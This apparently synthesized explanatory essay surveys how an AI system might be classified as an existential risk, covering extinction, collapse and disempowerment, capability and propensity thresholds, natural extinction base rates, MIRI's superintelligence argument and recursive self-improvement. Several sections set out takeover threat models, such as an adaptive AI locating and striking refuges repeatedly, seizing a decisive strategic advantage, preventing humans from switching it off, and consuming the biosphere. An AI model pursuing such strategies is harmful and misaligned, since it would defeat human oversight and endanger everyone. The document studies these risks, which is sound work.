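# Capability thresholds for classifying an AI system as an existential risk

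## What it means to classify an AI system as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the usual examples. Artificial intelligence has long been a candidate too. As Kasirzadeh recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 about machines dominating people, the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom began to analyze the worry systematically in 2002.

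To classify an AI system as an existential risk is to say that this particular system, rather than AI as a technology, might end humanity. A chess program clearly poses no such threat, while a machine that could kill everyone and was about to do so clearly would. Most of the argument is about the systems in between, and which abilities, tendencies or connections to the world make a dangerous system a threat to the whole human future. Developers and legislators need an answer because they must decide which systems require the strictest safeguards before any such disaster has happened.

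Kasirzadeh distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Calling an AI system an existential risk uses the second meaning. It means that the system could cause an existential catastrophe, but doesn't specify how likely that is.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a good future. Such a risk must affect all or almost all future generations, and its severity must be "crushing", which for Bostrom means death or a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, groups existential catastrophes by the outcome they make permanent: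 a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form it cannot escape.

The two definitions differ on whether machines could count as humanity's continuation. Bostrom uses "humanity" to cover any intelligent life that began on Earth, so machine successors might in principle qualify. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise allows that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Kasirzadeh considers only human beings, as most writing on AI risk does. Under that definition, a machine that replaces people has caused an existential catastrophe whether or not it is sentient.

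Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, work with three endpoints, and these serve well for comparing claims about AI:

- **Extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible collapse:** people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with every realistic means of getting it back, even if they are numerous and well off.

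The endpoints can overlap, and none has to come before another. The last is the hardest to define because someone has to judge which kinds of influence matter and whose. It also differs from Ord's locked-in dystopia because people could lose control of the future and still live comfortably.

### Why the death toll does not settle the matter

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future human history. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion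 people at a time, at least 10^16 human lives of normal length are at stake.

A war that killed 99% of the world's roughly eight billion people would leave about 80 million survivors. It would be the worst thing that has ever happened, but it might still not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who disagrees would need to explain why recovery would fail. Ord sketched one explanation in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, in which the catastrophe ruins the environment as well as civilisation.

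Suppose governments, firms and armies hand one decision after another to AI systems that make those decisions better than people do. Each step is sensible. After some decades, elections still take place, but no vote or court order changes what the systems do, and no one knows how to run anything without them. If people can still regain control, this is a bad period in history, but Sienicki and Sienicki would count a permanent loss of control as an existential outcome even if nobody died.

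They also put the relationship into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* the probability that humanity, given that catastrophe, avoids all three endpoints. Let *r* be the probability of reaching an endpoint with no such catastrophe at all, as in the slow handover. Then:

P(existential outcome) = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

In a hypothetical case where the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and humanity would have a 90% chance of recovering, the first term contributes 1%. If the chance of recovery falls to 50%, the term contributes 5%, even though the AI is just as likely to cause the catastrophe. The formula does not estimate the real values, but it makes it difficult to move from "this system could do terrible damage" to "this system could end the human future" without saying something about *Q*.

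If a catastrophe leaves survivors, no one can know soon afterwards that it is permanent. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses AI to seize the whole world, where an early observer might be nearly sure that the regime will last forever but could not know it. Classifying an AI system as an existential risk therefore has to rest on a forecast about recovery, because proof of permanence would come too late to be useful.

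*Catastrophic risk* is the lesser category, a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover, but usage is loose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones and gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic scale. Each law or company framework sets its own figure.

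*Loss of control* can be a catastrophe or an existential catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) rightly bases its whole scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", because it separates catastrophes from existential catastrophes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* also includes cases where people passively cede control.

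Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, looked at how writers use the term "loss of control". They collected 40 loss-of-control scenarios and found only 12 concrete enough to plot by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. Eight of the 12 described enormous but containable damage, and four reached the existential end of the scale. Much of what people call loss of control is therefore evidently meant to be survivable, though 12 scenarios are a small basis for a taxonomy. Stix and colleagues also left out disempowerment as too uncertain, so their graph doesn't cover scenarios in which humans lose power to AI without bloodshed.

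### Capability, propensity and access

Two people discussing the same system can misunderstand each other if one means what it can do and the other means what it will do. *Capability* means what a system can do when testers fully draw out its abilities and give it the resources it needs. *Propensity* means what it tends to do in actual use. *Access* covers the tools, permissions, money, machines and people through which it can affect the world. Stix and colleagues divide access further into "affordances" (the opportunities open to a system) and permissions (what it has authority to do with them). For example, a system might have a working connection to a social media site and use it to read posts, but lack permission to publish them.

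The same AI model can be more dangerous in one setting than in another. Suppose a military uses two copies of a model, one to scan and transliterate old documents in an archive and the other as part of active targeting. Both occasionally misread something and carry on regardless. A misreading garbles a name in the archive but may get people killed in the targeting system, even though it happens no more often there.

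Capability matters as well as access, because a capable system could obtain some access for itself. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access.

Propensity needs to be measured separately from capability, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows why mathematically. The standard model of ability gives the probability of success on a task as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply the probability rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. The paper models propensity by multiplying two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only when the propensity lies within a band.

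One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless chooser takes the chance of $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so both do worse on average than they could, even if they are good at arithmetic. In tests on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tests covered mild tendencies, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result supports measuring capability and propensity separately but provides little evidence about lethal dispositions. It also suggests that a threshold of "anything above this level" is natural for capability but less suitable for propensity.

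Regulators also make these distinctions. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires AI developers to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

### What a threshold can be

A threshold is a point on a scale, and people set thresholds for different purposes, which fire can illustrate. Oxygen is a *necessary condition* for fire because nothing burns without it, but oxygen alone does not start a fire. Fuel, oxygen and enough heat are *jointly required*. Dropping a lit match into petrol vapour in open air is, for practical purposes, a *sufficient condition*. A smoke alarm has a *warning level*, which its makers set well below the point of danger, accepting some false alarms.

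All four appear in the debate about AI. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could acquire for itself, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control. They call this a necessary precondition for disaster, which would still need a trigger, either misalignment (the system's goals conflict with what people intend) or an ordinary malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that must be present together: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. Anyone who believes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would threaten humanity whatever its goals or surroundings is proposing a sufficient condition. The EU's AI Act sets a warning level. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act presumes that a model trained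 with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. This threshold measures the computation used to train a model, and a model can exceed it without being able to hurt anybody.

One plausible route to catastrophe without a property refutes the claim that the property is necessary, and one system that has the property but poses no such threat refutes the claim that it is sufficient. Sienicki and Sienicki apply both tests to five properties: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. A system with little autonomy could still assist a murderous user, so autonomy is not necessary on every route. Intellectual power alone is not sufficient, because a system could be brilliant at mathematics but unable to affect anything beyond its users' screens.

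Neither test applies to a warning level, which can fairly be criticized only for triggering too late or too often. Bostrom justifies such caution with the example of a cave that is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside, even when the cave is in fact empty. A developer may likewise treat a system as dangerous because it cannot tell whether the system is safe, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the system could end humanity.

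There is no agreed capability threshold for loss of control. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities are needed, which smaller skills they consist of, or at what level each becomes critical. Thresholds for single capabilities also tend to miss cases where two moderate capabilities together achieve what neither could alone. In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute still listed practical thresholds among the research yet to be done. It also cautioned that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system could produce. A system that scores below a threshold may therefore have capabilities that testers failed to elicit.

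### Recurring properties and rival answers

Some properties come up in almost every version of the argument. *Self-correction* is the ability to notice that an action has failed and to repair or replace the plan without human help. Any attempt to kill or subdue billions of scattered people would run into surprises, so a system without this ability might be unable to finish, unless one uncorrected act were enough. *Persistence* is the ability of a system or its activity to continue over time, through interruptions and without human upkeep. It is unclear whether software that depends on people for electricity and spare parts could outlast them, or whether it would have to. The *capacity to act against human interests* can mean either being able to do so or being inclined to. This leaves open whether a system with the ability but not the inclination should count, given that a person could supply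 the aim.

The conventional threshold is superintelligence, an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Some researchers set the threshold lower, at systems that can plan and that understand how power over people would affect their plans. Others focus less on how a system thinks than on whether any group of people could still stop it, as in the definition of "prepotent AI". A stricter test, associated with four requirements from the research organisation RAND, is whether the system could physically kill everyone, including the last survivors. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, no single system need cross a threshold, because many smaller AI-driven disruptions could weaken society until a shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. Companies and legislators use working thresholds based on a model's capabilities, the amount of computing used to build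 it, or the amount of harm specified in a legal definition of catastrophe.

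## How an AI threat differs from catastrophes that kill species without intelligence

More than 99% of the species that have ever existed are now extinct, as Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Most disappeared long before people existed, so extinction doesn't require intelligence. But intelligence lets people respond to threats in ways dinosaurs could not, and it might also let an AI system counter those responses.

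### How species without intelligence die out

The asteroid that hit the Earth 66 million years ago blocked out so much sunlight that plants stopped growing, and most large animals starved. Other extinctions are slower. The climate warms, and a species adapted to cold runs out of cold places. A new competitor eats the same food and breeds faster. People clear a forest, and the species that lived only there die out. Disease can also cause extinction. *Extinction accounts*, a 2026 paper on the tree snails of French Polynesia, gives the fungal infection chytridiomycosis as an example of a threat particular to amphibians.

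A cause of extinction does not have to be more intelligent than the species it kills. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

Some of humanity's protection is biological. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a wide range, a large population and a varied diet, all of which rats have too. Unlike rats, people can also plan for threats. Astronomers may find an asteroid decades before it arrives, and engineers may be able to deflect it. If they fail, people can eat stored food, and the survivors can learn from books how to make a plough. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, therefore argues that a catastrophe would have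 to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and that human efforts to learn about it and respond would have to fall short.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort these abilities into three layers. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting. *Response* stops it from growing into a global one. *Resilience* keeps some people alive, and able to recover, after a global catastrophe has happened. A threat must get through all three to cause extinction, so its probability of doing so is a product:

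*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents long-term recovery. *e* has much the same role as the chance of failing to recover in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify threats by how they get past each layer of defence. An asteroid has a natural origin, and its effects are global almost as soon as it hits. It kills the survivors by ruining their habitat, since dust in the atmosphere could prevent farming for years. People can do little at the response stage, and *g* is close to 1. An epidemic starts small and grows, which gives people time to act.

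"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" gives the example of an AI system that improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Prevention fails because nobody foresaw the threat, and response fails because a single improvement in an algorithm multiplies the system's power. Resilience fails because the system deliberately tries to reach everyone, which the paper calls *agency*. The other direct ways to kill everyone are to be everywhere people could live, like a sufficiently deadly toxin spread through the atmosphere, or to travel with them, like a virus. A threat without any of these advantages would need extraordinary luck to reach the last person.

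### How dangerous nature is

Humanity survived most of its history with few of these defences, so its age puts an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that natural causes together produce a constant extinction rate, μ, per year. The probability that a species lasts *t* years is then e^(−μ*t*), and a rate is implausibly high if it would make humanity's survival to date extremely unlikely.

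*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting that long. At 1 in 87,000 it would have one chance in ten. Higher risks than the first figure are almost certainly wrong, then, and higher risks than the second are unlikely. An older starting point lowers both ceilings:

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that leaves a 1 in a million chance |
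|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so humanity's survival could reflect luck rather than a low risk of natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that humanity's long history is still evidence against a high risk. If natural extinction were very likely, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, and would have short histories. In their simplest model of this bias, the ceilings on natural extinction risk rise by less than a factor of two. The argument fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because every species able to do the calculation would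 then have a long history, however dangerous its world. They find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Other evidence also suggests that the natural extinction risk is low. The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, well under the ceilings inferred from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, argue that the background rate for species in general is substantially below the usual benchmark of one per million. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Critch and Krueger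 (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, get a looser limit of about 1% per century at most. Their much cruder calculation applies Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of something that hasn't happened in *n* trials at 1/(*n* + 2), to the last 100 centuries.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, accepts that natural hazards have probably stayed much the same but objects that the people exposed to them have changed. A severe solar storm, which a Stone Age band would have seen only as an aurora, could now damage the power grids on which billions of people depend. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, so humanity's 200,000 years of survival is poor evidence about whether civilisation would collapse, or recover afterwards. Baum is right, so the low upper bounds on natural risk apply only to extinction,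 not to irreversible collapse.

Estimates based on humanity's long survival don't apply to AI, since no earlier generation lived with it. Baum quotes a rule of thumb for events that have never happened, which sets the annual probability at 1/(3*n*) after *n* years. It gives about 2 in a million for human extinction from natural causes, 0.4% for nuclear weapons (counting from 1945 to 2022), and 33% for a technology that is one year old. The last figure is high because one year provides hardly any data, and a harmless technology of the same age would get the same figure.

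### Threats that respond to defences

If the historical record can't settle how dangerous AI is, the argument has to rest on how an AI threat would behave. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts such a threat with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup. A power-seeking AI system that had escaped control would resist attempts to stop it, and might be more intelligent than the people making them.

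An asteroid doesn't respond to defences, so they keep their value against it. It won't change course to dodge a rocket built to deflect it, and stocking a bunker doesn't make the asteroid more likely to land there. Against an adaptive threat, the same bunker may lose its value once the attacker learns where it is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make this point about agency in general, noting that an actor who wants no survivors can anticipate survival plans and respond to them.

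Pathogens can adapt without intelligence, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics or new variants of a virus evade immunity to old ones. But evolution responds only to defences that already exist, and it has no tendency to direct a pathogen towards the last uninfected communities. A human enemy can prepare for a vaccine that is still being planned and can seek out those communities. A sufficiently capable AI system might also do both, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place human and machine attackers in the same category.

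Suppose that humanity has 100 separate refuges, such as bunkers, submarines and remote islands, and that each has an independent 5% chance of surviving a global catastrophe. Although each refuge would probably fail, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

Suppose the blow comes three times. A given refuge has a 0.05³ chance of surviving all three, or 1 in 8,000, and the chance that at least one of the hundred survives is 1 − (1 − 0.05³)^100, or about 1.2%. After two blows it is still 22%. Natural catastrophes would very rarely happen three times in quick succession. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list impacts by asteroids at least 5 km across as occurring about once in 6 million years, so the chance of a second one within a century of the first is about 1 in 60,000. But an attacker that notices survivors can try again as soon as it has the means.

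The calculation assumes that the refuges fail independently, and that a refuge that survives one blow has the same 5% chance of surviving the next. Both assumptions are fragile. If all 100 refuges use the same design of air filter, they may all survive or all fail, and the chance that anyone survives even the first blow drops from 99.4% towards 5%. But if five refuges are too deep to damage and the other 95 cannot survive any blow, a refuge picked at random still has a 5% chance of surviving the first blow, and the same five will survive every later one.

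An adaptive attacker breaks the second assumption in its own favour. If it uses the first blow to locate the survivors, and this cuts each refuge's chance of surviving to 1% in each of the second and third blows, the overall chance of survival falls from 1.2% to about 0.05%. The survivors can adapt too, by moving, digging deeper or attacking the attacker. The 1.2% figure is therefore a poor forecast, but the example shows why a threat that can return and correct its mistakes weakens the resilience layer far more than its first blow would suggest.

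An opponent that reacts also has weaknesses that an asteroid lacks, because people can deceive it, deter it or bargain with it. Not every AI catastrophe would involve such an opponent. Richards and colleagues describe a flawed AI system inside an autonomous nuclear strike system, where unexpected behaviour could have drastic consequences without any superintelligence. Once the missiles had landed, that system might do nothing further, and the survivors would face a ruined world but no pursuer, much as they would after an asteroid impact. The adaptive argument applies to AI systems that can observe the results of their actions and continue against resistance. It gives no reason to fear other AI systems more than any other dangerous machine.

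### Intelligence as a source of danger

Intelligence helps defend humans against extinction, but it also lets them create hazards that no other species creates for itself, such as nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their highest upper bound for all natural causes combined. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption and Kennedy's odds were a guess, but they conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones.

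It is therefore unclear whether intelligence makes a species safer overall, since it lets people build warheads as well as deflect asteroids. AI could likewise raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Critch and Krueger suggest that safe systems could automate much of the work of preventing other catastrophes.

A popular argument for worrying about AI is that humans control the fate of other species, such as chimpanzees, because humans are more intelligent, so people should hesitate before building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People can also influence how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

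Humans have had a mixed effect on other species. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) have disappeared since 1500, or 0.45% of the 22,760 that conservationists have assessed. The rate of extinction peaked more than a century ago. A low count of extinct genera is compatible with a great deal of damage, because a genus survives as long as one of its species does, and a species can lose nearly all its members without going extinct. Still, most kinds of life have survived five centuries of domination by a far more intelligent species, and some animals, such as rats, pigeons and chickens, have become more numerous.

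Most of the losses were side effects. About 76% of the lost genera lived only on islands, where the main cause of extinction has been invasive species, many of which people brought with them. *Open border ecosystems* cites an estimate that links invasive predators to 58% of recent extinctions among birds, mammals and reptiles. In French Polynesia, people introduced a predatory snail to control another snail that was eating crops, and it also ate the native tree snails. *Extinction accounts* reports that 52% of the tree snails' family died out within ten years. Today the chief threat is habitat destruction, according to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, which describes later work by the same two researchers.

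Richards and colleagues say that one species eliminates another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or altering its environment, and that current AI does none of these to people. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and somebody would have to automate everything from mining to power stations before it could do without them. Richards and colleagues expect each step towards that automation to give people a chance to intervene. Their argument is reasonable for AI that still needs people, but it is much less reassuring about AI with its own industry, because that industry could alter the environment as thoroughly as human farming has.

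Much wildlife may also have survived alongside humans in large part because humans depend on the living world. People breathe the same air as other animals and eat plants, so they would die if they destroyed it, but a machine would need neither air nor plants. Extinctions on islands offer no reassurance either, because the species that died out were mostly those with nowhere else to go, and people would be in much the same position if an AI industry spread across the whole planet.

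### Would other life survive?

Whether an AI catastrophe would spare other species depends on how it happened. An AI-designed plague that infected only humans might leave most wildlife better off. A slow loss of human control in which nobody died would not necessarily harm animals more than people already do. Arguments that other species would be destroyed too concern what an AI system might do after taking control from humans.

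*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, argues that the side effects of an AI takeover could kill even remote communities that had survived any attack and that the AI system had no reason to hunt down. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and a pandemic slows as people become immune, but an industrial base that keeps doubling stops only when it runs short of matter and energy. Long before then, it might have covered the land with factories and heated the planet beyond what humans or any other animals could survive.

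*But why would the AI kill us?* adds that living things are fuel. Its author recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. A system could leave the plants alone and get the same energy by collecting ten days of sunlight on an equal area elsewhere, so this motive is weaker than it sounds. The land under the plants is probably a stronger motive, because it receives sunlight every day.

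An AI system with the resources of space available to it would give up very little by sparing life on Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. Preserving the Earth would require a larger sacrifice, but probably less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a very slight concern for living things might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. The notes estimate that if misaligned AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance of literal human extinction, and that about half of all people would die on average. They also point out that an AI with only a slight concern for people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, so human survival wouldn't guarantee the survival of nature. These are one researcher's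 guesses, which the notes describe as low-effort and very speculative.

*Poll* (Jo, 2025) asked users of an online forum whether the next existential catastrophe would probably wipe out all animal sentience, and opinion there was also divided. One user put the chance at about 80% if an AI had already killed all humans. Another thought the moon and the asteroids would be more worth exploiting than the remoter parts of the ocean. The outcome depends on the system's goals and how far it expands, and nobody knows either.

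Whether other species survive affects how bad the outcome would be more than whether it counts as existential. If only human beings count, a catastrophe that kills every person is existential even if every other animal lives. On Bostrom's broader definition of humanity, the fate of other species matters more, because one of them might eventually evolve intelligence. Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, argues that this could change which risks deserve priority. The asteroid of 66 million years ago left small mammals alive, and humans are descended from them. An AI system that consumed the biosphere and remained afterward would leave no life from which intelligence could evolve again.

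Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new intelligent species would evolve after an asteroid had killed all humans, and that its future would be worth half as much as ours. The asteroid would then destroy 75% of long-term value, against 100% for an AI system that killed everything, which makes the AI catastrophe a third worse. The difference in probability can easily outweigh this. An asteroid 5 km across or larger has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of hitting Earth in a given century, and it might not kill everyone. If AI takeover had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century, and Redwood Research's 25% estimate of the chance that a takeover would cause human extinction were right, the risk of extinction from AI would be 1 in 4,000, fifteen times the chance of such an impact. Someone who thinks a takeover is practically impossible will rank the asteroid as the greater risk, even if an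 AI system would also kill other species.

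## The view that superintelligence is the threshold

The best-known proposal puts the threshold at superintelligence. Bostrom gave the idea its standard form. In an essay for the website Edge, he put the threshold at a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". A chess engine does not qualify, because it beats people only at chess.

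Intelligence alone doesn't kill anyone, so the case also needs Bostrom's idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as a position strong enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. Whether a technology provides that advantage depends on the holder's rivals, so one that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be harder than destroying it, which has to succeed only once, because a ruler has to withstand every later challenge.

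Whether a superintelligent system has a decisive strategic advantage depends on its position relative to everyone else. Two superintelligent systems with opposing goals might each prevent the other from gaining that advantage. Anyone who puts the threshold at superintelligence therefore has to show that superintelligence reliably brings the advantage, and that the system would use it in ways people could not survive.

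### From intelligence to extinction

*The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the argument most compactly. MIRI has studied the subject for two decades. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made a similar case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

MIRI starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best within a year. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Brains also have physical limits that computers lack. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Go is a favourable example because its rules are fixed and a program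 can practise against itself, neither of which is true of politics or medicine. But MIRI's claim requires only that human intelligence is not the highest level possible, which is hard to dispute.

The next step in the argument is that general ability leads to technology, and technology to power. MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about two centuries of thinking every week. Their better technology would let them win a war against everyone else, just as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

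Thinking is only part of research, though. Suppose a project needs nine months of thought and one month of laboratory tests. Thinking 10,000 times faster cuts the nine months to about 40 minutes, but the tests still take a month, so the project finishes only ten times faster. MIRI accepts that tests would be a bottleneck, but replies that such fast thinkers would plan as carefully as the designers of space probes, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow quicker experiments. That may well be right for some technologies. Evidence from Go can't settle how much it would help against eight billion people with armies, and that question remains open.

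The next claim is that most goals conflict with human survival. MIRI expects any superintelligence to pursue goals persistently, because carrying out long projects in a surprising world requires it. Pursuing a goal can do harm without hostility. The chess program Stockfish takes pieces and closes off escape routes because doing so helps it win. For almost any goal, a system would do better with more resources and with no humans able to switch it off or build a rival. Developers also don't know how to give a system exactly the goal they intend. Similarly, natural selection favored humans who left descendants, but humans came to want other things, such as ice cream.

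*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the conflict of goals as uncertain. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths, but others dispute this, and a system might recognise such truths without acting on them. Redwood Research's estimates also raise the possibility that a system with even a slight concern for people could spare them while giving up very little.

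MIRI's threshold therefore combines two conditions, superintelligence and the wrong goals. A superintelligence with the right goals would not be a threat, and MIRI believes one is possible in principle. It treats superintelligence as sufficient for disaster only because it expects today's methods to produce the wrong goals.

### No second try

Engineers usually test their designs and fix what breaks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this approach fails for superintelligence. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Developers can test a design only in the first period, but it has to work in the second.

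Their example is that you are considering making a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but his good behavior while the townspeople can still beat him up doesn't show what he would do with an army. Fooling an AI into believing that it has real power doesn't solve the problem either, because a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one that poses the danger.

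Critics object to the idea of a single leap to superintelligence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests a chain in which each AI system only has to align a slightly more capable successor, that is, give it the intended goals. In the forum discussion of *The Problem*, one critic estimated that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely.

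The two sides differ most here, and each is partly right. Small steps make it less likely that a new system's mind will be wholly unfamiliar, but they don't remove the first moment when some system could really take over. People could not have learned much about that moment from Bob's good behaviour in a slightly larger town. Still, a series of near-human systems might give people better defences and better ways of reading an AI's goals before then.

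A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. MIRI's research leadership, by contrast, puts the probability of human extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term.

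### How a system could carry itself across the line

A developer who builds a system clearly below the threshold might still end up with one above it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process is usually called *recursive self-improvement*.

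Whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases fewer than one new neutron on average and runs away if each releases more than one. The same arithmetic applies to a simple model of self-improvement in which the first round adds 10 points of ability and each later round adds *k* times as much as the one before. If *k* is 0.5, the total gain never exceeds 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 points. If *k* is 0.9, it never exceeds 100. If *k* is 1.1, the total passes 11,000 after 50 rounds and keeps growing. A small change in *k* can therefore make the difference between a limited gain and an unlimited one, and nobody knows its value for AI or whether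 it would stay constant.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that start-ups and the leading developers are pursuing AI self-improvement in earnest. Conitzer also ran a small experiment as an ordinary user, giving an AI system one general prompt to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, partly because an ordinary user gets little computing power. The experiment is good evidence that AI can carry out the steps of building a model, but much weaker evidence that it can invent a better kind of model than itself.

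Estimates vary of how long it would take to get from human-level AI researchers to vastly superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* cites one investigation that puts it at under a year. Part of the reasoning is that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, so a developer with one automated researcher could run many copies.

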